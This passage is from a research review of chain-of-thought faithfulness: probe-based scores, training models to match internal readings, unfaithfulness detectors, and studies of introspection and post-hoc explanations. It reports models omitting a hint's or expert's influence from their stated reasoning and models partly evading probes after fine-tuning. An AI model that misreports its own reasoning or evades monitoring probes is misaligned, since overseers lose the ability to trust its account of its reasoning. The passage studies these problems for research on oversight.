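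The patching results don't establish that. Blending the correct activation with the original did more damage than replacing the original completely, probably because the average of two activations from different solutions is unlike anything the model normally processes. If the content of the correct activation were the problem, full replacement should have done more damage. An activation from a correct solution also carries details of that solution, which may not fit the new text around it. In the 7B model, subtracting only the error direction raised accuracy from 33 to 47 percent on the same small set of problems. The signal may therefore have some influence on what the model writes, though none of these edits reliably turned a wrong solution into a right one.

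## Scoring written reasoning against internal readings

Summarizing such comparisons in one score per model would let researchers rank models by how accurately they describe their reasoning, and perhaps train them to do it better. Hong and colleagues proposed a score called CoT-Interpretability Alignment and measured it on three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They treat the internal reading as correct and score the written reasoning by how well it matches. A low score can therefore mean that the written reasoning is misleading or that the internal reading is wrong.

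### Two labels for every response

For each task, Hong and colleagues choose one route to the answer and give every response two yes-or-no labels. The internal label records whether an interpretability tool detects the model taking that route, and the text label records whether the written reasoning shows that route.

One task uses two-step questions such as "Who is the mother of the spouse of Hailey Bieber?", where the intermediate answer, or bridge entity, is Justin Bieber. The researchers prompt the model to name the bridge entity before it answers. The text label is "yes" if the correct name appears at the end of the first written step and again at the start of the second. For the internal label, the researchers train a linear probe on single-step questions such as "The spouse of Hailey Bieber is" to predict the first token of the answer from the activation at the last token of her name.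 They then apply the probe to her name in the two-step question, and again where the model repeats her name in its first written step. The internal label is "yes" if the probe predicts the first token of Justin Bieber's name at either place.

Another task uses multiple-choice questions that end with a misleading hint, such as "I think the answer is (D)". Here the route is use of the hint. To train the probe, the researchers compare the probability of the hinted option with and without the hint, and count the hint as used if the probability rises by more than 0.1. For the text label, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks the reasoning for any awareness of the hint. The paper's main text places the probe at the last token of the hint, but its appendix places it at the answer letter. The position matters because, by the answer letter, the model has finished reasoning and the activation contains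 the option it chose.

The last task is two-digit multiplication. For 39 × 44, the model has to write the partial products 156 and 1,560 and then add them to get 1,716. The route is adding the written partial products. The researchers change one partial product by between 1 and 9, let the model continue, and then do the same with the other. If they change 156 to 159 and the model writes 1,719, it has used the written number. They record a "yes" if either change produces such a match. Otherwise, they conclude the model recalled the answer directly. A probe then learns to predict this yes-or-no result from the activation just before the sum. The text label is "yes" if the written partial products add up to the stated answer.

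### From labels to a score

Let $a$ be the share of responses where both labels are "yes" and $d$ the share where both are "no". In the remaining responses, either only the internal label is "yes" ($b$) or only the text label is ($c$). The score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2a}{2a+b+c} + \frac{2d}{2d+b+c}\right)$$

Statisticians call this a macro F1 score. The first fraction measures agreement on "yes" and the second agreement on "no". For Gemma 2 on two-step questions, $a$ is 16.4 percent, $b$ is 0, $c$ is 54.3 and $d$ is 29.3. The fractions are 32.8/87.1 = 0.377 and 58.6/112.9 = 0.519, so the score is their average, 0.448.

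| Task | Model | Both "yes" | Internal only | Text only | Both "no" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 12.2% | 17.5% | 32.0% | 38.4% | 0.467 |
| | Qwen3 8B | 11.1% | 0.1% | 42.9% | 45.9% | 0.511 |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 16.4% | 0.0% | 54.3% | 29.3% | 0.448 |
| Hinted questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8% | 27.0% | 4.6% | 57.6% | 0.595 |
| | Qwen3 8B | 3.7% | 10.1% | 9.0% | 77.2% | 0.586 |
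| | Gemma 2 9B | 9.0% | 29.9% | 2.0% | 59.1% | 0.574 |
| Multiplication | Llama 3.1 8B | 12.2% | 26.2% | 7.9% | 53.7% | 0.587 |
| | Qwen3 8B | 58.4% | 7.9% | 23.6% | 10.2% | 0.590 |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 54.4% | 6.0% | 15.8% | 23.8% | 0.759 |

The scores range from 0.448 to 0.759, but they are hard to interpret on their own. Qwen3 scores far lower on hinted questions than Gemma does on multiplications, even though its two labels agree slightly more often (80.9 percent compared with 78.2 percent). This is because the formula gives the rarer label as much weight as the more common one, and Qwen3's labels seldom agree when either is "yes". The score expected from guessing also varies. Shuffling Gemma's text labels across the two-step questions would still give about 0.35.

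The score also cannot be compared with agreement figures from other studies. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, for instance, reports agreement on 61.9 percent of reasoning steps across nine models, but that figure measures whether an answer forms inside the model at the same point as it appears in the text.

The most common mismatch depends on the task. For all three models, most mismatches on two-step questions are cases where the reasoning names a bridge entity that the probe doesn't find. With hints, most mismatches in Llama and Gemma are omissions. Their reasoning acknowledges the hint in only 23 to 29 percent of the cases where the probe finds that it influenced the answer. On multiplication, Qwen3 and Gemma often write partial products that add up correctly but, according to the internal label, didn't produce the answer.

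More accurate models don't necessarily score higher. Gemma is the most accurate of the three on two-step questions and has the lowest score. Hong and colleagues also tested the larger Qwen3 14B on multiplication, using the altered partial products directly instead of a probe. It answered 80.5 percent of the problems correctly, compared with 76.3 percent for the 8B model, but its sum followed an altered partial product in only 45.6 percent of cases, compared with 66.3 percent for the 8B model. The 14B model's score was 0.524. A stronger model may have memorized more products and rely less on the steps it writes, though one larger model on one task can't establish a trend.

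### Mismatches that may not be false reports

Hong and colleagues interpret the "text only" cases on two-step questions as shortcuts, in which the written chain includes Justin Bieber but the model reached the answer without him. The reading doesn't establish this, because the probe was applied only at Hailey Bieber's name. The model may retrieve her husband a few tokens later and then work from his written name, as the models trained on invented facts apparently did.

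The "text only" column also includes chains that name a wrong bridge entity that the probe doesn't find. The models answered only 20 to 33 percent of these questions correctly, so such chains may be common. The paper doesn't separate them from chains that name the right entity.

As a check, the researchers used the tuned lens, which gave the same internal label as the probe for 86 to 92 percent of the questions. This agreement is only limited confirmation. The probe found the bridge entity in only 11 to 21 percent of cases, so most of the agreement comes from questions where both tools found nothing. Two tools that each picked 15 percent of the questions at random would agree on about 75 percent. The tools also read the same two positions, so both would miss a name that the model retrieves later.

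On multiplication, some mismatches are arithmetic slips. For 62 × 79, Qwen3 correctly wrote the partial products 558 and 4,340 but gave their sum as 4,858 instead of 4,898. The text label is "no" because the written sum is wrong, while the internal label is "yes" because the probe finds that the model used the partial products. The score counts this as unfaithful, although the text shows which numbers the model added and what result it got. Hong and colleagues allow for "faithful but wrong" bridge entities but not for wrong sums. Mismatches of this kind are the most common in Llama.

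The "recall" label is also broad, covering every case in which the sum doesn't exactly match an altered partial product. This includes cases where the model detects the planted error and works around it, as GPT-OSS-20B often did in its additions. The count of answers that didn't depend on the written steps may therefore be too high.

The probe seems to detect more than whether an answer is correct. In Qwen3, it gave an average score of 0.585 to wrong answers that followed the altered numbers and 0.340 to correct answers that didn't. In Gemma the gap was smaller, 0.595 against 0.496. A second measure, based on the model's attention to the partial products, matched the altered-number test on 65.3 percent of Qwen3's problems, slightly less than always answering "yes" would have.

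The text label for hints has a different problem. The judging model labels a response "yes" if its reasoning shows any awareness of the hint, even when the reasoning rejects it. In one example, a bag of five lemons costs $2.00 and the hint points to a unit price of $0.10. Qwen3 worked out $0.40 and said the suggested $0.10 was incorrect, so the text label is "yes". If the probe correctly detects no influence from the hint, the response counts as a mismatch even though its account of the hint is accurate.

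When Hong and colleagues let Qwen3 8B write a long chain of reasoning before answering, its score on hinted questions fell from 0.586 to 0.352, below every score in the table. In 60 percent of responses, the reasoning discussed a hint that, according to the probe, the model had not used. But when a hint did influence the answer, the full output acknowledged it more than 90 percent of the time, compared with about 27 percent without long reasoning. The long reasoning was therefore much more useful for finding hidden influences, despite its lower score.

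Without the reasoning, the final answers in the same responses acknowledged an influential hint in only 24 to 41 percent of cases. A version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned hints far less often than Qwen3 and scored 0.595, but about half of its outputs contained no answer letter and were excluded from the measurement.

Another judge might also have labelled the texts differently. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. A search for fixed phrases found that 74.4 percent acknowledged the hint. Adding language-model judges raised the figure to 82.6 percent. A separate judge, told to count only mentions that mattered to the argument, gave a figure of 69.7 percent.

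### How a faulty probe lowers the score

Even with perfect text labels, errors in the probe would make an honest model look unfaithful. Suppose a model takes the chosen route in 20 percent of its responses and always reports correctly whether it did. The probe detects 80 percent of the responses that take the route (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 90 percent of those that don't (its specificity). These invented numbers imply an overall accuracy of 88 percent, within the 83 to 91 percent that Hong and colleagues report for their probes on held-out data.

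| | Text reports the route | Text doesn't report it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds the route | 16% | 8% |
| Probe doesn't find it | 4% | 72% |

The labels disagree on 12 percent of responses, and the score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{32}{32+12} + \frac{144}{144+12}\right) \approx 0.825$$

In 8 percent of responses, the model would appear to have concealed its route, and every one of those accusations would be false.

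The highest possible score also depends on how often the model takes the route. If it does so in only 5 percent of responses, the same probe produces slightly fewer mismatches (10.5 percent), but a perfectly truthful model's score falls to about 0.69. A model rarely influenced by hints would therefore score lower than one often influenced by them, even if both reported every influence accurately.

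Errors of this size can't explain all the scores in the table. The probe would have to miss the bridge entity in about 54 percent of responses to account for Gemma's result on two-step questions. That is still possible, because the held-out accuracy doesn't measure how often a model told to write a name has already retrieved it at the positions the probe reads.

A probe can also become less reliable when the model writes differently. The hint probe for Qwen3 reached an F1 score of 0.920 on short responses, but only 0.775 on responses with long reasoning. Hong and colleagues trained a new probe on the long responses, which reached 0.894. If they had kept the old one, some of the difference they measured between the two kinds of response would have come from the probe.

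### Training models to match the readings

Hong and colleagues then trained the models to bring the two labels together. In the simplest method, they sampled several responses to each question, kept those whose labels agreed, and fine-tuned the model on them whether or not the answers were correct. The other two methods, DPO and GRPO, rewarded both accuracy and agreement:

$$\text{reward} = \text{reward for accuracy} + \lambda \cdot [\text{the labels agree}]$$

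The bracket equals 1 if the labels agree and 0 otherwise. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 1. DPO trains the model to prefer high-reward responses over low-reward ones, and GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for its group.

The best method for each model and task raised the score by 0.088 to 0.241. The largest gain was Gemma's on two-step questions, from 0.448 to 0.689. Accuracy barely changed on two-step and hinted questions but rose on multiplication, for example from 62.9 to 81.4 percent in Gemma. Rewarding accuracy alone left the scores near or below where they started, so better answers don't explain the gains.

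Training seems to have changed how the models multiply. Among responses whose labels had moved towards agreement, altering a written partial product changed the output in 29 percent of cases before training and 72 percent after, averaged over the three models. After training, the text matched the computation more closely because the models made more use of the steps they wrote, which is the most promising result in the study.

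The jump from 29 to 72 percent overstates the overall effect. The researchers selected these responses using a probe that had learned to predict the outcome of almost the same test, so some increase was likely from the selection alone. Across the whole test set, the change was in the same direction but smaller. In Qwen3, the largest shift from recalling answers to using the partial products involved a net 7.6 percent of responses.

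After training, the text on two-step questions changed, but the internal readings mostly stayed the same. When asked where the developer of the game *Plane Crazy* is listed, Llama named PopCap Games as the developer before training, while the probe found the correct company, InnerWorkings. After training, Llama named InnerWorkings. Its final answer was NASDAQ both times.

The most common change in Qwen3 was less clearly an improvement. A net 21 percent of responses moved from "text only" to "no" on both labels. Hong and colleagues conclude that the model had stopped writing down a step it had not performed. But under their labelling rule, a response also gets "no" on both labels if it names a wrong bridge entity that the probe detects. The training may therefore have rewarded the model for writing whichever name the probe could detect, whether or not the model used it.

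Their causal check doesn't settle this. They replaced the activation at the probed layer with one for a different bridge entity, which changed the output in 61.2 percent of the relevant responses before training and 64.5 percent after. They take the similar rates as evidence that the computation stayed the same. But in most of these responses, the probe hadn't found the correct bridge entity. If the model wasn't using a bridge entity there, it is odd that replacing the activation changed so many outputs. The probe may have missed a bridge entity the model was using, or the replacement may simply have disrupted the model, which could also produce these rates because the check counts any change in the output.

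With hints, the largest change was that Qwen3 stopped mentioning hints that the probe classified as unused. This raised the score but also removed accurate remarks like the one about the lemons. If the probe had missed a hint's influence, the same training would teach the model not to mention that influence.

One of the paper's examples of improved reporting shows another side effect. In a question about teaching preschoolers to do forward rolls, Llama originally gave the correct answer, C, without mentioning a hint that pointed to D. After training, it mentioned the hint but switched to D, the wrong answer.

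Training on a probe's output is risky because a model can improve its score by changing what the probe detects instead of becoming more faithful. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that the outcome depends on the training method. Toxicity remained detectable after preference training with DPO, but the model partly evaded the probe after supervised fine-tuning with it. Researchers can also judge toxicity by reading the output, but they have no comparable way to check whether a model used a bridge entity.

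To check whether the trained models had only adapted to one probe, Hong and colleagues also measured them with tools left out of training. Those scores rose too, which makes that explanation less likely. But for two-step questions, the second tool misses the same things as the first, and for hints, it measures the behaviour that the probe was trained to predict. The gains on multiplication are easier to trust, because altering the partial products is a better safeguard: a model can't consistently produce the new sum without using the altered number.

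### A detector based on Jacobian-lens readings

Instead of choosing a route for each task, researchers can train a detector on chains that people have already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, built such a detector, VERITAS, from Jacobian-lens readings. They start with pairs of chains for the same question, one faithful and one unfaithful, and divide each chain into five phases. For every layer $\ell$ and phase $p$, they compute the average difference between the activations:

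$$\Delta_{\ell,p} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{questions}}\left(h^{\text{faithful}}_{\ell,p} - h^{\text{unfaithful}}_{\ell,p}\right)$$

They compare this difference with the lens directions for about 2,000 words and keep the closest few as "anchors", including "text", "provided" and "assess". For a new chain, they measure how closely the activations align with the anchors at each layer and phase. A linear classifier then uses the alignment at each point, its average for each anchor, and whether it keeps changing in the same direction.

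They tested the detector on five sets of labelled chains and scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful chains and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. Guessing would score 0.5. The detector averaged 0.749 with activations from Qwen3 4B and 0.737 with activations from Llama 3.1 8B. The strongest alternatives reached 0.655 and 0.644. Results ranged from 0.884 on one set of hinted questions to about 0.63 on biomedical questions.

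The main difficulty is that other models wrote most of these chains. Wang and colleagues gave each question and finished chain to Qwen3 or Llama and recorded that model's activations on the text. Those activations can't show how a different model, such as GPT-4o-mini, arrived at its answer. On such chains, the detector is a text classifier that uses a second language model to analyse the text. It may be a good one, but its success isn't evidence about the computation that produced the chain.

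In BonaFide, the set of hinted questions, every answer follows a misleading hint, and a chain counts as faithful if it admits this, so the evidence for the label is in the text. A classifier based on word counts might do well here, but Wang and colleagues didn't include one. They did compare their detector with language models that judged the text, but these had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and scored 0.581 and 0.425 on BonaFide. These models are weak baselines because they did little better than guessing at whether a text mentions a hint.

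The other four sets come from FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of about 1,300 chains labelled by human experts. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, found that 69 percent of the chains labelled unfaithful had led to wrong answers. Predicting unfaithfulness only from whether the answer was wrong gave an AUC of 0.696. They suspect the annotators could see whether the answer was correct, which would partly explain the link. A detector can therefore do fairly well on this benchmark by recognising wrong answers. Wang and colleagues don't report results separately for right and wrong answers, so it isn't clear how much of their detector's performance comes from this.

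Angdembay and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini to judge the chains without seeing the correct answers. It reached an AUC of 0.782 overall, 0.830 on correct answers and 0.679 on wrong ones. The Jacobian-lens detector averages about 0.77 with Qwen3 and 0.71 with Llama across the same four sets. These AUCs were calculated differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a somewhat stronger judge would have removed most of the detector's lead.

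The audit also found that a common behavioural measure tended to rank unfaithful chains above faithful ones. This measure deletes one step at a time and treats a chain as more faithful if the deletions change the model's confidence in its answer. Its AUC was 0.349, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, whereas an answer that came from elsewhere may depend more on the text written to support it.

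Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, try to compare the internal and written reasoning more directly. They trace small circuits for a few important tokens in each sentence and turn them into a graph of the model's internal reasoning. They then build a second graph to represent the written reasoning and use the distance between the graphs as the unfaithfulness score. They report better results than earlier detectors on FaithCoT-Bench. However, the second graph also consists of activations, averaged over each sentence, so the score compares two internal representations of the text. A large distance therefore doesn't show that any particular statement is false.

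### Comparing probes with text classifiers

A probe can predict a label without detecting anything the text leaves out, because activations also encode the words already written. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) proposes treating a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats both always guessing the most common label and a classifier given only the text. The usual text classifier uses TF-IDF, which counts words and word pairs and gives more weight to rare ones.

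Probes often outperform text-only baselines by very little. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to detect responses that flatter or defer to the user. On Gemma 3 12B's responses, a TF-IDF baseline had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.97, and the probes scored 0.01 to 0.03 higher. On Llama 3.1 8B, they scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher. Most of what the probes detected was already evident in the text of the responses.

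The timing of a reading also affects the comparison. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that decide whether to intervene or stay silent. Before the models wrote any reasoning, probes predicted the decision only slightly better than a TF-IDF classifier using the prompt, so an apparent early decision could mostly reflect how predictable the outcome was from the prompt. After the reasoning, the probes' lead was much larger, but the classifier still used only the prompt, so some of that lead may have come from what the models had written.

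Angdembay and colleagues ran a more demanding comparison on chains in which a model switched to a hinted answer without mentioning the hint. On Llama, their probe reached an AUC of 0.752, compared with 0.646 for the best alternative, a probe that had access only to the question. On Qwen 2.5, their probe reached 0.835, and the best alternative was a text classifier at 0.751. The question-only probe did better than chance because the hinted chains came from problems the model had first got wrong, so signs of difficulty helped identify them.

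Their best evidence that the model's internals contain information missing from the text comes from the wrong answers in FaithCoT-Bench. Among these, a probe on Llama distinguished faithful from unfaithful reasoning with an AUC of 0.67, while text classifiers did no better than chance. The probe's scores were almost uncorrelated with the GPT-4o-mini judge's, and combining the two improved on the judge alone. This result covers only 144 chains of thought, and the corresponding probe on Qwen 2.5 didn't clearly beat chance.

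Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied a similar problem in three small models. When a model gives the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, it may have followed the hint or chosen that answer anyway. Their probe at the end of the reasoning distinguished these cases better than GPT-5 nano did by reading the whole chain of thought. A probe applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano.

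The probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-5 nano had only a description of the task, so the comparison doesn't show that the text lacked the information. The researchers also gave hints for every option, so a model that would have chosen the hinted option anyway was often right, while one that switched to it was often wrong. The probe might therefore succeed partly by detecting wrong answers.

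The probe could also identify which option the hint had named. In Qwen3, the probe's accuracy was 99 percent at the start of the reasoning, dropped to near chance in the middle and rose to 95 percent at the end. Accuracy was still high when the model rejected the hint.

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues tested probes, TF-IDF and GPT-5.2 on nine tasks that are hard to solve by reading the chain of thought. In one, a prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured the correct answer, and the task was to determine whether the model had deferred to the professor or would have chosen that answer anyway. The score was the accuracy on one kind of case multiplied by the accuracy on the other, so guessing gives 0.25. On questions like those used for training, GPT-5.2 scored 0.77, a linear probe 0.66 and TF-IDF 0.65. On a new set of questions about everyday physics, GPT-5.2 without examples fell to 0.46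 and TF-IDF to 0.40, while a probe that could draw on the whole chain scored highest, at 0.67.

The ranking of methods changed when a user, rather than a professor, stated a preference. A linear probe scored 0.81 on the moral dilemmas it had trained on, but probes dropped to chance on questions about sarcasm, where TF-IDF performed best. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty between the options during its reasoning had an AUC of 0.83 on the sarcasm questions, about as good as the best methods. A probe that seems to detect deference may therefore be detecting the model's uncertainty. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, the later paper on these tasks, reports that no method is best on all of them, and that good results on familiar data often come from shortcuts in the data.

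## Explanations given after the answer

Haiku had already answered the sum when it said that it had carried the 1. A model explaining its answer afterward may draw on the computation that produced the answer, or it may make up a likely story from the question and the answer. A made-up story can turn out to be true, so an accurate explanation doesn't prove that the model drew on that computation.

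### An influence that explanations leave out

Eftekharizadeh's experiment with the misleading expert used 2,116 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Without the sentence about the expert, the models chose the wrong option named in that sentence about 22 percent of the time.

| Model | Rise in choosing the expert's option | Explanations that mention the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
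| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |

A fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, followed the expert less often (a rise of 29.7 points) and also credited the expert in under 2 percent of its explanations. Qwen3 8B mentioned the expert much more often when it had resisted the advice (16.7 percent) than when it had followed it (3.1 percent).

For these counts, Eftekharizadeh read every explanation that a word search flagged, then screened the rest and found only eight mentions the search had missed. But each explanation stopped after 48 tokens, which cut off seven of those eight mentions just before they named the expert. Longer explanations might therefore credit the expert somewhat more often.

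An explanation can also depend on the expert's opinion without mentioning the expert, so the study then examines activations. The prompt contains the question with the expert's opinion, an answer line giving the option the expert favours, and the start of an explanation, ending in "Because". In a second version, the expert favours a different wrong option, but the answer line stays the same. Eftekharizadeh edits activations in the first version and measures how far the probabilities for the next word move towards those of the second. A score of 1 means the edit moves them as far as changing the expert's opinion in the prompt does.

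Many edits will move those probabilities for reasons unrelated to the expert. Each test therefore has a control, an edit of the same kind that contains no information about which option the expert chose. Only the difference counts as evidence:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(\text{test edit}) - \Delta(\text{control edit})$$

Here $\Delta$ is the score just described.

### Three tests of the explanation

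Component attribution disables or replaces components of the network one at a time to test whether a few of them account for most of the expert's effect on the explanation. A component can score highly just because the model needs it to write any text, so the control is a random set of components of the same kind from the same layers. On one set of questions, the top components had 2.42 times the effect of the random ones. On a separate set, the ratio was 1.85, below the 2.0 that Eftekharizadeh had required, and the effect was also too small compared with its spread. The method can detect a strong effect, as it did in an earlier trial with a different cue, where 24 of 476 components recovered 91 percent of the cue's effect on the answer itself.

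Transport copies activations from the run in which the model answered into the run in which it explains. This moved the explanation's probabilities by 0.194, but activations from a run in which the expert had favoured the other option moved them by 0.189. Almost all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of which option the expert favoured, so it is little evidence that the explanation drew on the earlier computation. In a version with prompts of equal length, the part of the effect that depended on the expert's choice was −0.0017, with a confidence interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

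The remaining test looks for a direction in the activations that represents the expert's choice. For question $i$ and expert's option $c$, Eftekharizadeh treats the activation as a sum of a part due to the question, a part due to the option, and noise:

$$h_{i,c} = \alpha_i + \beta_c + \varepsilon_{i,c}$$

Subtracting the two versions of a question removes $\alpha_i$ and leaves the difference between two options, $\beta_{X'} - \beta_X$, plus noise. Combining many such differences gives an estimate of $\beta$ for every option. On new questions, these estimates explained 94 to 97 percent of the variation between the two versions, depending on the model, so the expert's choice could be clearly decoded.

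To test whether the explanation used it, Eftekharizadeh rescaled the difference to a direction $v$ of length 1 and edited the activation at the last token before the answer. One edit erased everything along the direction:

$$h \leftarrow h - \langle h, v\rangle\, v$$

The other replaced that part with its value from the version in which the expert had chosen differently. Eftekharizadeh used two controls. One was a random direction drawn to match the general spread of the activations. The other was a direction fitted by the same procedure, but with the labels for each expert's choice scrambled.

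Erasing the direction had the largest effect in Llama 3.2 3B, where the fit had an R² of 0.95. The score was 0.0028, clearly better than for the random direction in all three repetitions. But the direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect, with edits of about the same size. This undermines the conclusion that the explanation uses the expert's opinion, which the random control alone would have supported, even though the scrambled-label control isn't a perfect match because scrambling also changes which pairs of options the procedure compares. Qwen3 1.7B showed no measurable effect, and in Qwen3 8B the effect was about 0.01 percent of that from rewriting the opinion.

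Llama 3.2 1B passed, with a score of 0.00047 for replacing the expert's choice, which beat both controls every time. But that edit was about three times as large as the scrambled-direction edit and twelve times as large as the random-direction edit, so its size could explain the advantage. When Eftekharizadeh erased the direction instead, the edits were similar in size and the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

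### Why the result is "not established"

These results leave open whether the explanations draw on the expert's opinion, according to Eftekharizadeh's own rule for failed tests. That caution is justified because the edits along the recovered direction change only one position in one layer, and the sentence about the expert stays in the prompt, where the model can still use it when generating the explanation. The edits were made in the layer where the expert's choice was easiest to recover, which was layer 3 in the Qwen3 1.7B test and layer 2 in the Llama 3.2 3B test. Activations in these layers still mostly reflect the words of the prompt. The test would have missed an influence that passed through later layers, several positions at once or a non-linear code.

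Two features of the design also limit what a positive result could have meant. The answer line always gives the expert's original option, so the model sometimes has to justify an answer it would not have chosen. Changing the expert's opinion also changes whether the expert agrees with that answer, so a model could react to the disagreement without using which option the expert favors.

A model can reread the prompt when it explains its answer, which is a problem for any study of this kind. An explanation that mentioned the expert could be correct because the sentence about the expert is in the prompt, without using anything from the computation that produced the answer. A bridge entity or a subtotal would be a harder test because it isn't in the prompt, so the model would have to recover it from earlier activations or work it out again.

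### Contents that can reach a report

A model can report some of its internal contents. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the Jacobian lens returned "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the soccer direction with the rugby direction, Claude named rugby.

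Gurnee and colleagues then asked which part of a concept's representation makes it reportable. They recorded Claude's activations on prompts such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. As with the bridge entities, they split each result into a lens part, here built from 16 lens directions, and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, but swapping along it put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. An equally large swap along the remainder did so in 5 percent, and a swap along ordinary lens directions in 88 percent. When the researchers kept later layers from rebuilding the concept along lens directions, the remainder's success rate fell from 5 percent to zero.

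The lens part's success is unsurprising, as the researchers acknowledge, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on the words a model produces. The weakness of the remainder is more informative. Most of what distinguishes rugby from other concepts inside Claude had almost no direct effect on its report, so a model could hold a good deal of information about a concept that it couldn't put into words.

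Asking a model a question can change its intermediate results, as with line lengths. When Claude had to supply the next word of one passage, it gave the adjective "unacceptable", but the lens showed no word naming that part of speech anywhere in the passage. When Claude was asked which part of speech would come next, the lens showed such words at three positions. If Claude said that it chose "unacceptable" because the sentence needed an adjective, the explanation could be true but use a label that Claude formed only after someone asked.

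### Claims about earlier activations

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found a case in which a claim made after an output did depend on earlier activations. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as Claude Opus 4.1's response and then asked about it. Claude called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added a vector for "bread" to the activations before the inserted response, Claude accepted the word as intended. The visible conversation was the same in both cases, so Claude must have used something else to judge whether it had intended the word.

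That is the kind of dependence the cue study looked for and couldn't establish. The dependence doesn't make the claim true, though. Claude took responsibility for a word it had never chosen, because the earlier activations indicated that it had. The claim was also about whether Claude had meant to say "bread", which is a much simpler question than how it arrived at an answer.

In a related experiment, Lindsey told Claude that someone might have injected a thought into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. With the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 percent of the time. They reported the injection before the concept had affected any text, so they could not have inferred it from their own output. Lindsey warns that other details in these replies, such as how the thought felt, may be made up.

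Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, offer a simpler account: that the model only detects that its state is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept but nobody changed its activations. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when told to distinguish the two. The Claude models were not available for this test. Sensitivity to unusual states could explain why a model says it notices something, but it wouldn't by itself explain how Opus named the right concept.

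Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which a model learns from examples to predict labels computed from its own activations. A classifier given only the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, did at least as well as the model. When the researchers removed the connection between the labels and the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. The same comparison would be useful for ordinary explanations, because if someone who sees only the question and the answer can guess the explanation equally well, its accuracy is no evidence that the model used anything internal.

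### Asking models whether something changed

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, measured how well open models can report changes to their own activations. The study altered activations in eight models with roughly 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked each one whether its computation had changed. It also included matching "sham" runs in which nothing was altered. To check whether a correct report needed information from inside the model, the study added runs with a random disturbance and a separate copy of the model that received only the visible text.

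None of the eight models distinguished altered runs from sham runs better than chance. For the two that Ferrara tested most thoroughly, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, the AUC was 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of runs. The information was present, however, because a linear probe at the altered layer detected the change with 95.8 percent accuracy in Qwen and 75.0 percent in Mistral. A few layers later, probes classified all 48 test examples correctly.

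Qwen answered on essentially every run that nothing had changed, so its answers could not distinguish altered runs from sham runs. When it also rated its confidence, the ratings separated the two with an AUC of 0.647. Its near-constant "no" answers may therefore have hidden a weak sensitivity to the alterations.

After Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen on 400 alterations, the model correctly identified all 100 new ones and all 100 sham runs. This shows that the test could register a correct report. But the trained model only had to detect a large, artificial disturbance at one layer, not describe what the activations had represented before or after it.

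### Training models to explain themselves

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the results of interpretability experiments to train models to answer three kinds of question: which inputs activate a given feature, how patching an activation would change an output, and how removing a hint from the prompt would change an answer. For example, a researcher might take an activation from a sentence about Rome and patch it into "Paris is the capital of". The model had to predict whether the output would change and, if so, to what.

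The table shows how often the prediction was exactly right when Qwen3 8B was the model to be explained.

| Model giving the explanation | Patched activation | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

After the same kind of training, Qwen described itself much better than Llama described Qwen. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning a model can use its own internals in a way another model cannot.

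The researchers' results for features suggest that a model can explain another model's features about as well as its own if the two models have similar activations. When the features came from Llama 3.1 8B, that model's descriptions scored 76.2 out of 100, and those of the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0. Qwen scored 70.3. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 63.9, which rose to 74.1 after the researchers pretrained a map from Llama 3.1 8B's activations to its own. In this task, the explaining model receives the feature as a vector. A model with similar activations can interpret the vector more or less as it is, while other models need it mapped to their own activations first.

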